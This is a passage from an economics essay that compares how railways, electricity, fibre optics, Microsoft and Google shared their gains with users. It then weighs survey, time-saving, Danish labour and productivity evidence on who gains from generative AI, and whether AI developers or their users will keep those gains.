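Fogel measured the value of American railways by estimating how much more it would have cost to ship the goods of 1890 by water and wagon. This difference, which he called the social saving, came to 0.6% of national income for farm products moving from the Midwest to the East and South, according to Davis, an economic historian who reviewed Fogel's 1964 book. For shorter hauls within regions, it was as much as 2.8%, or about 1% if the country had built more canals and better roads. After adding other freight, Fogel put the total at no more than 4.7%. Davis wrote that without railways,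 Americans would have reached their income of 1 January 1890 by 31 March of that year.

Economists have disputed this number ever since. Critics pointed out that the method counts the savings on transport but ignores what cheaper transport did to other industries. Sears, for instance, listed more than 7,000 types of goods in its 1897 mail-order catalogue, and canals couldn't have supported a business like that.

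*Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013) estimates that removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 64%, and that extra canals would have prevented only 13% of the loss. This is a fall in the price of land, so it can't be compared directly with Fogel's estimate, which is a share of one year's income. *Railroads, Market Integration, and Aggregate Productivity Growth*, by Hornbeck and Rotemberg, gives a more comparable figure, finding that productivity across the economy would have been 25% lower. That figure includes the growth of manufacturers that gained access to larger markets. It is about five times Fogel's upper limit, and much of the difference consists of spillovers.

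In Britain, railway passengers gained mainly by saving time. *Time is money* (Leunig, 2006) estimated the social saving from passenger trains at 14% of national income in 1912, of which time savings made up more than 10 percentage points. That estimate assumes people would have made all the same journeys by coach or on foot, when most would have stayed at home. Consumer surplus, at 6%, is a better measure of what passengers gained. Much of this gain was leisure time, which appears in neither the railways' revenue nor national income.

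Many of the investors who paid for Britain's railways did badly. Parliament approved a huge number of new lines in the 1840s, during a boom known as the Railway Mania. In *The Railway Mania*, Odlyzko (2012) compared what promoters had promised with what happened.

| Per mile of track | New lines, promised | New lines, actual | East Anglian Railway, promised | East Anglian Railway, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
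| Cost to build | £20,000 | £30,000–40,000 | £8,786 | £18,342 |
| Yearly revenue | £2,000 | £1,000–1,500 | £1,070 | £687 |
| Revenue as a share of cost | 10% | 2.5–5% | 12% | 4% |

The figures in the last row are before the costs of coal, staff and repairs. An index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders, but Odlyzko concluded that fraud was a minor cause. The companies had built too much track at too high a cost.

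Competition for the same passengers made things worse. Campbell and Turner's *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (2015) reconstructed every possible rail journey in 1843 and 1850. In 1843, 67% of the sections of track had no alternative route. By 1850, only 18% of those same sections still had none. For example, the London and South Western Railway had the only line from London to Southampton, which was 80 miles long, until the Great Western built a connection that let passengers make most of the trip on its trains, a journey of about 88 miles in total.

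Between 1843 and 1850, passenger numbers on British railways rose 180%, but passenger receipts rose only 109%, so each passenger brought in about a quarter less. Profit per mile at the established companies fell from £1,811 to £1,231. Dividends fell from 7% of the shares' face value in 1847 to 2.7% at the end of 1850, and never again came close to their earlier peak.

Campbell and Turner compare the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might have been better off if none had expanded, but a company that didn't expand would have lost traffic to those that did. Their managers were therefore behaving sensibly, and larger networks earned better returns in 1850.

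Some of the money that investors lost gave passengers cheap travel, but some was spent on track that Britain didn't need. The country built about 20,000 miles of line when 13,000 would have been enough, according to an estimate in *Railways as Patient Capital* (Lewis and Offer, 2021). The land, iron and labour in the surplus lines could have been used for other things, so investors' losses are not a measure of what the public gained.

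### Electricity

Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and about half by 1919. Early users often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else, which saved little. Manufacturers gained more when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory around the flow of work. The historian Paul David estimated in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that the spread of these motors accounted for about half of the sharp rise in manufacturing productivity growth during the 1920s.

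This is a clear example of what Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described, since customers' inventions created much of the value. No power company could have charged a factory for the idea of moving its machines. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that electrification spread more widely through the American economy than information technology had, although the price of computing fell much more.

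Politics also limited what the suppliers kept. Lewis and Offer argue that once a service becomes a necessity, voters press politicians to hold down its price. British water companies could at first earn up to 10% on their capital, but governments forced this down to 4%, less than the cost of raising the money. Public bodies owned most of Britain's electricity supply by the 1920s, while regulated private monopolies became the norm in the United States. If a regulator lets a utility earn 7% on $100 million of equipment, the utility makes $7 million a year whether electricity saves its customers $20 million or $200 million.

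A regulated utility is also protected from competitors, so its investors exchange the chance of a fortune for a steadier income. British railway shareholders in the 1840s had neither the chance of a fortune nor a steady income.

### Fibre-optic cable around 2000

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) describes how American telecommunications companies began a construction boom in 1997 that turned into a bust in 2000. Forecasts of demand were badly wrong. A popular claim was that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. In early 1998 Andrew Odlyzko reported that AT&T's internet traffic had only doubled during 1997. Few people in the industry paid attention, according to a history published by the optics society Optica.

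*The Perils of Irrational Exuberance*, in the telecommunications trade publication ISE Magazine, includes an estimate that 95% of the fibre was unused in 2001. The share of money wasted was not necessarily that high. Digging the trench is a large part of the cost, so it makes sense to lay many more strands than a company needs at first. Companies also learned to send more data down each strand, so they had to light fewer.

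Some of the apparent glut was also double counting. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the routes companies owned from those they leased or swapped among themselves. By that count, companies leased and swapped too much but didn't build too many physical networks. The evidence of waste is therefore weaker than for British railways. Investors could still lose heavily, because prices fell and many of the companies had borrowed to build.

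Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $22.4 billion of assets on its books. New investors later agreed to buy 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million, which valued the business at about $400 million. The cables still worked, and the new owners could profit at prices that would have ruined the old ones. The Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, described a buyer's market for long-distance capacity in 2003. Internet companies and their users then got bandwidth for less than the networks had cost to build.

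### Microsoft and Google, which kept large profits

In the year to June 2000, Microsoft had revenue of about $23 billion and a net profit of $9.4 billion, or 41% of revenue. In 1999, an American court found that Microsoft's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs was at least 95%.

Teece's framework explains most of this. Copyright stopped competitors from selling copies of Windows, and copying its functions wasn't enough because customers wanted the system with the most programs, and programmers wrote for the system with the most customers. Microsoft therefore controlled a specialised asset that thousands of other companies had helped to build at their own expense. Each additional copy of Windows cost almost nothing to make, and PC makers competed fiercely with each other.

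The court also found evidence that Microsoft was free to set its own prices. In 1997, Microsoft considered charging $49 for an upgrade to Windows 98, but an internal study found that $89 would bring in the most revenue, and Microsoft chose $89. In a competitive market, a rival would have undercut Microsoft by selling something similar for $49 or less, as the rival toolmaker undercut the programmer's original supplier.

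Google's search engine is free to users, and advertisers pay for it. In 2024 the division of Google that includes search, YouTube and Android made an operating profit of $121 billion on revenue of $305 billion. But Google has to share its gains with the owners of a complementary asset, the default search setting on phones and browsers. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion to be the default, with the largest share going to Apple.

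Even when a technology company's profits are enormous, they may be a small part of the value its technology creates. When Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers surveyed Americans in 2017, the median person wanted $17,530 to give up all search engines for a year. Google's American revenue that year was about $200 per internet user, or around 1% of that amount.

The comparison overstates the value Google adds, because a person who lost access to it could use Bing instead. If Google's results are worth $300 a year more than Bing's to a typical user, Google adds only that $300, and $200 is large compared with it. Fogel's argument about canals applies here too. Search engines as a group may pass nearly all of their value on to users, while the leading company keeps much of the extra value it provides over the next best choice.

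## How much AI's users gain, as measured so far

Some economists have valued AI chatbots by asking people how much money they would accept to go without them, a method also used for search engines. Others have counted the hours AI saves, tracked the pay and jobs of people who use it, or looked for its effects in national statistics. Their results range from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to no measurable effect, mostly because each method measures something different.

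### What people would want to be paid to go without AI

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the Wall Street Journal that Americans gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google took in about $7 billion from it in the United States that year, according to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). In slides on the method, Collis multiplied 82.3 million users by an average value of $98 a month for 12 months.

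The $98 comes from a survey that asked AI users whether they would give up every AI tool for a month in return for a sum of money.

| Offer for one month | Share who would keep AI | Added to the average by this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.8 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.1 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.9 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $5.8 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.3 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $26.6 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $49.6 |

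The last column, which isn't in the slides, shows how much each step adds to the average. Between $150 and $400, for example, about 20% of users on average would turn the money down, so that $250 step adds about $50. The amounts in the column add up to $98.

Around 44% of users would give up AI for a month for $1, and half would do it for a little over $3. Half of the $98 comes from the answers to the two highest offers. The national total therefore depends mainly on a minority who say they would refuse large sums.

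In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) repeated the survey in March 2026 with about 1,900 people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* adds a third wave from July 2026.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average value per month | $98.00 | $124.50 | Slightly lower |
| Median value per month | $3.39 | $11.48 | – |
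| American users aged 18–64 | 99 million | 115 million | Higher |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion | $183 billion |

The average and median for July 2025 match the curve in the slides, so the $97 billion for 2024 almost certainly combines 2025 survey answers with 2024 user numbers. A smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024 had a median of only $0.52, so the true figure for 2024 could be well below $97 billion.

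Part of the rise between 2025 and 2026 probably comes from a change in the survey's highest offer, which was $400 in the slides and $500 in March 2026. The method counts no value above that offer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that 12% of people refused even $500, so at least 12% would have refused every offer between $400 and $500. Counting that extra $100 for them adds at least $12 to the average, nearly half of the $26.50 increase.

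People who give up AI for a month can still use a search engine or ask a colleague, and they save the subscription fee. Their answers should already allow for both, which is a strength of the survey.

The survey question was hypothetical, so nobody had to give anything up. In the team's earlier experiments on free digital services, some participants risked losing access, as Brynjolfsson (2025) explained in a presentation. That risk gave them a reason to think hard about their answers that the survey's respondents lacked. People also tend to demand more to part with something they have than they would pay to get it. The sample came from an online survey panel, whose members may use AI more heavily than other users.

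Other weaknesses bias the estimate downward. Someone might lose more than twelve times as much from a year without AI as from a month without it, and the user count leaves out everyone over 64.

### Hours saved on particular tasks

At a wage of $35 an hour, the $124.50 average equals about three and a half hours of pay a month. Studies often find much larger time savings, though employees don't necessarily keep the time they save at work.

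*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research. The team, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, also studied 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and more than 2,600 specialised scientific models.

The seven-hour figure rests on scientists' memories or guesses, and the study had no comparison group working without AI. It recruited its 637 scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, according to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Among those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has a little over five left.

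Scientists also save time on some stages of research but then have to wait on later ones. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments, and 41% said they had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. A biologist who comes up with ideas twice as fast but can't run more experiments may not discover much more.

Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 user conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, and how long it took with Claude. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and its estimates implied a time saving of 80%.

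Anthropic tested how well Claude could estimate the length of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their actual hours. On a scale where 1 means ranking the tasks perfectly from shortest to longest, Claude scored 0.44 and the developers' own advance estimates scored 0.50. Claude was therefore nearly as good as the developers at judging which task is longer, but the test covered only programming, and only the time tasks take without AI.

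The 80% figure excludes time spent checking or rewriting Claude's work after the conversation ends. People also choose to bring Claude the tasks it does well. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 26% of American adults who use AI at work said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. An 80% saving means a task takes a fifth of the time, so most of the American users did not report a saving that large.

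Randomised trials, which give AI to some workers and not to others, are better evidence because researchers measure both groups. Anthropic listed savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14% from such trials, and one case in which AI made people slower. These trials mostly tested older models on narrow tasks. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review by the think tank International Center for Law & Economics, found large gains at the task and firm level, often with better quality.

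The choice between 80% and the trial results matters a great deal for the whole economy. Anthropic used a standard formula, known as Hulten's theorem, which in this case works out as:

productivity gain = sum over all tasks of (share of all wages × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI))

The formula uses the natural logarithm, ln, to turn a speed-up into a growth rate. If AI cuts a task to a fifth of the time, the speed-up is fivefold, and ln(5) is 1.61. Anthropic calculated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour if every American workplace adopted 2025's models over ten years. The formula gives about the same result if AI cuts the time spent on tasks worth 11% of all wages by 80%. The table keeps the 11% and changes only the time saved.

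| Time saved on each task | Gain after ten years | Added growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% (Claude's estimate) | 18% | 1.8 points |
| 56% | 9% | 0.9 points |
| 40% | 6% | 0.6 points |
| 26% | 3% | 0.3 points |
| 14% | 2% | 0.2 points |

AI use is also far from universal. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues found in a national survey that American workers use AI across many occupations and tasks, but that for most of those tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do them use it. Colleagues with nearly identical work differ in whether they use AI.

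However, the calculation assumes AI stays at its 2025 level, and newer models do much longer jobs. Anthropic is an extreme example of the effects heavy use can have. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour the company's employees worked. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts.

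Anthropic's employees then ran into a limit on how much they could read. Non-technical staff would need half of their working week just to read everything their agents write. Anthropic sells the product and employs people who are unusually good at using it, so its experience is more useful for predicting where the next bottleneck will be than for estimating what an ordinary company gains.

### Pay and hiring in Denmark

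If AI makes workers more productive, some of them should eventually earn more. Denmark is a good place to check because its tax records cover everyone's pay and hours, and researchers can link those records to surveys.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers held 11 kinds of jobs that AI chatbots can help with, such as accounting, teaching and software development. To estimate chatbots' effect on pay, the economists compared the change in users' pay since before ChatGPT with the change for similar workers who didn't use chatbots.

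Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbots had close to zero effect on workers' earnings and hours, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The effect was also close to zero for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved a lot of time. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained staff to use them, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day, but their pay didn't rise faster either.

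Chatbot users were more likely to move into a different occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but there were too few of them to change the average. AI may have helped them get those jobs, but ambitious people may also be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

The flat wage result mainly shows that whatever chatbot users gained by the end of 2024 hadn't reached their pay. Employers might still have received better work for the same pay, or workers might have had an easier day.

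Later Danish data show an effect on hiring. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and measured how far each firm's workforce later departed from its 2021–2022 growth trend. Compared with firms that reported no AI use, adopters were 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025.

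| Employment at adopting firms, late 2025 | Compared with earlier trend |
| --- | --- |
| Firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers | About 15% below |
| Larger firms | No clear change |
| Occupations exposed to AI | About 25% below |
| Other occupations | About 7% below |

The firms hired fewer people rather than laying staff off, and wages didn't change. The economists don't claim that AI caused the gap, because a firm that already plans to stay small may buy software to help it do so. The trend is also based on the recovery after the pandemic, so any firm that grew unusually fast in those years was likely to fall behind its own trend later.

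The two Danish studies don't fully agree. Humlum and Vestergaard found no unusual change in employment through December 2024 at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. By then, employment at the adopters in the central bank's study was already around 6% below trend. The studies define adoption differently, and Humlum and Vestergaard's covers only exposed occupations. Smaller firms may explain some of the difference, but neither study shows whether they do.

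If a firm does the same work with 11% fewer people, its output per worker is 12% higher. But the central bank's study measured employment, not output, so some firms that adopted AI may have done less work. Overall employment in Denmark hardly changed. Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, said that people who might have joined those firms seem to have found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026).

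### Productivity across the economy

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known cautious forecast in 2024. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would probably take over by the cost savings on that work, and both numbers were small. For example, if AI makes 5% of all work 14% cheaper, the whole economy becomes only 0.7% more productive. Collis cites his estimate as a gain of at most 0.71% over ten years. Wells (2026) notes in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* that Acemoglu thought very large gains would be hard to get from the tasks that models were then meant to do.

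The table compares forecasts of total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined amount of labour and capital. The dollar amounts apply each gain to an American economy of about $30 trillion.

| Forecast | Gain after about ten years | Yearly value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | At most 0.71% | $0.2 trillion |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 1.5% | $0.45 trillion |
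| Anthropic's calculation with 2025 models | About 11% | $3.4 trillion |

The second row comes from Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which projects that the gain will reach 3.7% by 2075. Anthropic's 11% is based on everybody adopting AI, and the company says it isn't a prediction. Acemoglu's inputs, by contrast, look dated because his forecast describes the models of 2024, and AI can now do far longer tasks. His formula still works with larger inputs, and Anthropic used essentially the same one to get a result fifteen times as large.

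American productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That equals the average since 1947 and is 0.3 percentage points above the average since 2019, based on the averages in Anthropic's paper. If AI caused the whole 0.3-point difference, it added less than $100 billion of output that year. The 2.1% figure is a first estimate, and the bureau revises these numbers.

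Brynjolfsson argued earlier in 2026 that AI's effect on US productivity was already visible, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. The government had revised job growth down by about 403,000, while the economy grew at a strong 3.7% in the fourth quarter. More output from fewer workers means higher productivity. Imas drew a similar conclusion in March in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* and noted that the economist Jason Furman had come to agree.

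This evidence is weak. A revision of 403,000 jobs is about a quarter of a percent of American employment, small enough that other causes could easily explain it. Building data centres also raises GDP, even if no one works faster because of them. The Decoder pointed out that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI has had only a small effect on total productivity so far. Productivity growth picked up in recent years, but mostly before generative AI spread. They found that most companies use AI lightly or not at all, though they expect large effects later. In *Firm Data on AI*, which uses company surveys, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) similarly found that many companies had adopted AI but few saw much impact on jobs or sales per worker.

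Their reading seems more persuasive than Brynjolfsson's for now, because a technology that most companies barely use can't have changed the national total by much, even if heavy users have gained a lot.

### Where 100 saved hours go

A large saving on a task can have almost no effect on GDP. For example, a law firm's staff might save 100 hours a month by drafting letters with Tern, a fictional AI tool.

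| What happens to the time | Hours | In GDP? | Does anyone benefit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking Tern's letters | 25 | No | No |
| Letters wait for a partner to sign them | 20 | No | No |
| Staff go home earlier | 15 | No | Yes, the staff |
| Extra letters that clients need | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Extra letters that only force the other side to reply | 10 | Yes | No |

GDP includes the output of 40 hours of work, and people benefit from 45, but only 30 hours are in both. GDP therefore counts 10 hours that don't benefit people and misses 15 that do. National statistics can contain both kinds of error even when their total is close to right.

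All of these losses occur in real workplaces, though nobody has measured how large they all are. Scientists and users of OpenAI's models spend part of their saved time checking. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 1,819 academic scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests. Going home early is probably less common, since 85% of the Danish chatbot users put their saved time into other tasks at work. Those tasks may be valuable, or they may have been left undone before because they weren't worth doing.

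GDP also leaves out some of what AI produces. If a tenant who would have paid a lawyer $300 for a letter gets one from a free chatbot, GDP falls by $300 and the tenant is $300 better off. Statisticians measure much of government output by what it costs, so a tax office that uses AI to answer the same number of letters with fewer people can appear to produce less.

The lawyer loses $300 of income. If the lawyer fills the hour with another client, that client gains a service and the tenant's saving is a gain for society. If the lawyer sits idle, the $300 has only moved from one person to another. A survey of the tenant would record the same benefit in both cases. Krogstrup's suggestion that Danish workers found jobs elsewhere is the most encouraging sign so far that people are using the freed time for other work, but it comes from a period when few firms had used AI for long.

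### Benefit per dollar of revenue

Estimates from choice experiments are the easiest to compare with revenue because both are in dollars per year. As published, only the 2024 figures cover the same country and year. The other rows change an assumption or update the numbers.

| Comparison | Yearly benefit to users | Revenue | Benefit per dollar of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2024, as published | $97 billion | $7 billion | $14 |
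| The same, ignoring value above $150 a month | $48 billion | $7 billion | $7 |
| The same, ignoring value above $55 a month | $22 billion | $7 billion | $3 |
| United States, March 2026, subscriptions only | $172 billion | About $7 billion | $24 |
| Mid-2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales worldwide | $183 billion | $105 billion | $1.70 |

The revenue figure for March 2026 is an estimate. About a quarter of users in the survey had a paid subscription, which implies roughly 29 million subscribers. At $20 a month each, they would pay $7 billion a year. If paid subscriptions are more common in the online panel than in the population, the revenue estimate is too high and the ratio too low.

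Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead compared the American surplus with $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025. At $116 billion, the surplus would be at least eight times as large. But the $14.2 billion comes from the research firm Gartner's mid-2025 forecast of spending on AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic alone reported $17.7 billion in revenue in 2025, though much of that came from businesses.

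The $1.70 in the last row is misleading because the revenue includes sales outside the United States, while the benefit covers only American individuals. Much of the revenue also comes from businesses, whose gains the survey doesn't measure. But the figure does show how quickly the comparison is changing. The two companies' combined annualised revenue grew about sixfold between 2025 and September 2026, while the estimated consumer surplus grew by 58%.

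For American consumers, a reasonable range is $3 to $24 of benefit for each dollar of sellers' revenue, and the lower half of that range is more reliable. Some of the difference between benefit and revenue is certainly real, since three quarters of users pay nothing. Even with most of the survey's highest valuations removed, users' benefit is still three times what the sellers received.

The rest of the gap depends on the method. The increase from $3 to $14 depends entirely on people who said they would turn down offers of more than $55 to go a month without AI, and no experiment with real money has tested whether they would. The $3 could be too high for 2024 if the December survey, with its median of $0.52, was more accurate.

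Collis's claim that consumers received about 93% of the gains in 2024 comes from dividing their estimated $97 billion gain by the sum of that gain and the sellers' $7 billion in revenue. This counts all of the sellers' revenue as gain, without subtracting the cost of running the models. At the 40% margin reported for Anthropic in 2025, the sellers' surplus would be $2.8 billion and the consumers' share would be 97%. Both percentages depend on the $97 billion estimate, which matters more than the exact share.

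The biggest omission is business customers, who supply most of Anthropic's revenue. Adding the time-saving estimates to the consumer surplus wouldn't fill this gap and may count some benefits twice, because nearly half of the people in the March survey used AI for work. Companies' spending on AI isn't a reliable measure of their gains either, since about half of the Danish firms that had adopted it said it wasn't yet profitable.

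## Whether developers or users will keep the gains

By the estimates so far, American consumers have gained several dollars for every dollar they paid AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic spent far more than they earned for most of that time, so the split between users and developers may change. Competition could hold prices near cost and leave most of the gain with users, or one developer could gain a large enough lead to charge much more. In either case, the companies that sell chips and computing capacity to developers could collect a large part of the money.

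### The case that users keep most

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson come closest to this view, since they estimated that consumers received about 93% of the American gains from generative AI in 2024. Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create gives it historical support. The argument that it will last runs as follows:

1. Rivals match the best model within months, and some of them give their models away.
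2. Customers switch to a better or cheaper model without much trouble.
3. Developers therefore have to cut prices until they earn little more than their costs.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how quickly free, open-weight models catch up with closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the models themselves private. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a closed model had reached the same score on an index that combines many tests.

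| Open-weight model | Released for download | Days behind on release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now led with 368.

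Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how models perform on unfamiliar work.

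The length of the lag matters because more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. If the lag is three months, a model competes with a free equivalent for about half of its best-selling period. If the lag is eight months, most customers have moved to the next model before the free one arrives. The published figures don't show whether sales of a Claude model drop when an open-weight equivalent appears, which would be the most direct test.

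The evidence on switching is mixed. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of models through one account. The ten most popular models in December 2025 had about 60% of usage that month, about 30% in September, and none in February, when they had not yet been released. Developers' shares also changed quickly. Anthropic's peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's passed 40% by the middle of the year, and Elon Musk's xAI took a large share from both in late August.

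OpenRouter's customers are mostly small software developers who chose a service designed for switching between models. The same study covers companies that use Microsoft's Azure cloud, and more than half of those used only one model in a given month. Most of the others put over 90% of their usage on a single model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude Sonnet, it mainly took usage from older versions of Sonnet. A customer can therefore change models every few months and stay with the same AI developer.

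*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a study of competition among AI developers, lists this kind of inertia among the forces that can help one company dominate a market. Anthropic's contracts let customers leave at short notice, but existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year earlier. Mowshowitz blames the company's slower third quarter partly on model quality, saying that users disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Revenue still grew 47% that quarter, so new spending more than made up for any customers who left.

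The price of any given level of AI ability has fallen sharply. Demirer and colleagues found that a model as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about a thousandth as much two years later. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months.

Customers mostly used the savings to buy better models. On OpenRouter in 2025, the average price they paid stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and ranged from $2 to $4 per million output tokens, while usage shifted to much more capable models. Developers of closed models also rarely cut the prices of existing models. Weighted by usage, the chance that a closed model's price changed in a given week was less than 1%, compared with more than 10% for open-weight models. Users can therefore gain a great deal while developers collect as much per token as before, which weakens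 the third step of the argument.

Anthropic's accounts weaken it further. Kahn reported that the company's cost of serving customers rose 135% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its revenue rose fourteenfold. Those figures imply that Anthropic spent almost 90 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 15 cents a year later. If competition had forced Anthropic to pass on its savings to customers, its margin would have stayed near 10%. Some of the change could come from customers choosing more expensive models or from the way Anthropic divides the cost of shared chips, but Anthropic clearly kept a large part of the improvement.

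The strongest counterargument is that a shortage of computing capacity made this possible and prices will fall once developers have capacity to spare. Anthropic has warned investors that it may have to lower its token prices, and price cuts and discounts already reduced its third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million.

How much a price cut would hurt developers depends on the price elasticity, the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimate that it is just above 1. If it is 1.1 and a developer with Anthropic's 85% gross margin halves its prices, usage roughly doubles and revenue rises by about 7%. But if each unit of usage still costs the same to serve, total costs also roughly double, and gross profit falls by about 12%.

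| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens sold | 100 | 214 |
| Revenue | $100 | $107 |
| Cost of serving customers | $15 | $32 |
| Gross profit | $85 | $75 |

The developer does more than twice the work for 12% less gross profit, and customers get the benefit. Its gross profit would probably fall by more than 12%, because the elasticity estimate comes from price differences between companies that host the same model, so some of the extra usage moved from one host to another. If every developer cut prices at once, total usage would rise by less.

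### The case that developers keep a large share

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares are betting on this outcome. Korinek and Vipra describe most of the reasoning behind it, although they present it as a risk to competition and not as a forecast:

1. Customers pay extra for the best model.
2. Training becomes so expensive that few companies can afford it.
3. Developers move into the software markets where their customers now make money.
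4. AI speeds up AI research, so the leader pulls further ahead.

Customers pay extra for closed models. Open-weight models on OpenRouter cost 87% less than closed models with the same test score, but their share rose only from 25% to 45% between January and August 2025, and was back at 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests miss important differences in ability, or that customers care about privacy, reputation and support.

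The extra payment may be getting smaller. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it charged $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Kimi scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

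A slightly better closed model therefore cost twice as much as Kimi, rather than seven times as much. Moonshot may be charging more than open-weight developers used to, which would help closed developers, but it set its price before anyone else could host the model. Once a developer releases a model for download, any company with enough chips can sell access to it, and by late 2025 at least ten companies were hosting each of 14 open-weight models.

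The premium also depends on the type of work. Programmers on OpenRouter used much more capable models than people who wanted translations, and customers doing search-engine marketing paid $1.40 per million tokens read, compared with $0.17 for translation customers. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* models this market. In its model, users with little to gain move to cheap open-weight models, users with a lot to gain stay with the premium ones, and the premium developer does best by cutting prices for those in between. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly predicts that open-weight models will spread mostly in repetitive, automated work.

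Anthropic's 85% gross margin is consistent with a company selling mainly to people with demanding work. Without data on tokens, investors can't tell how much of the margin comes from high prices that rivals could force down and how much from low inference costs.

The second premise, about training costs, is easier to follow with round numbers. The number of developers that a market can support is roughly:

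number of developers = gross profit of the whole industry ÷ yearly research cost of keeping up

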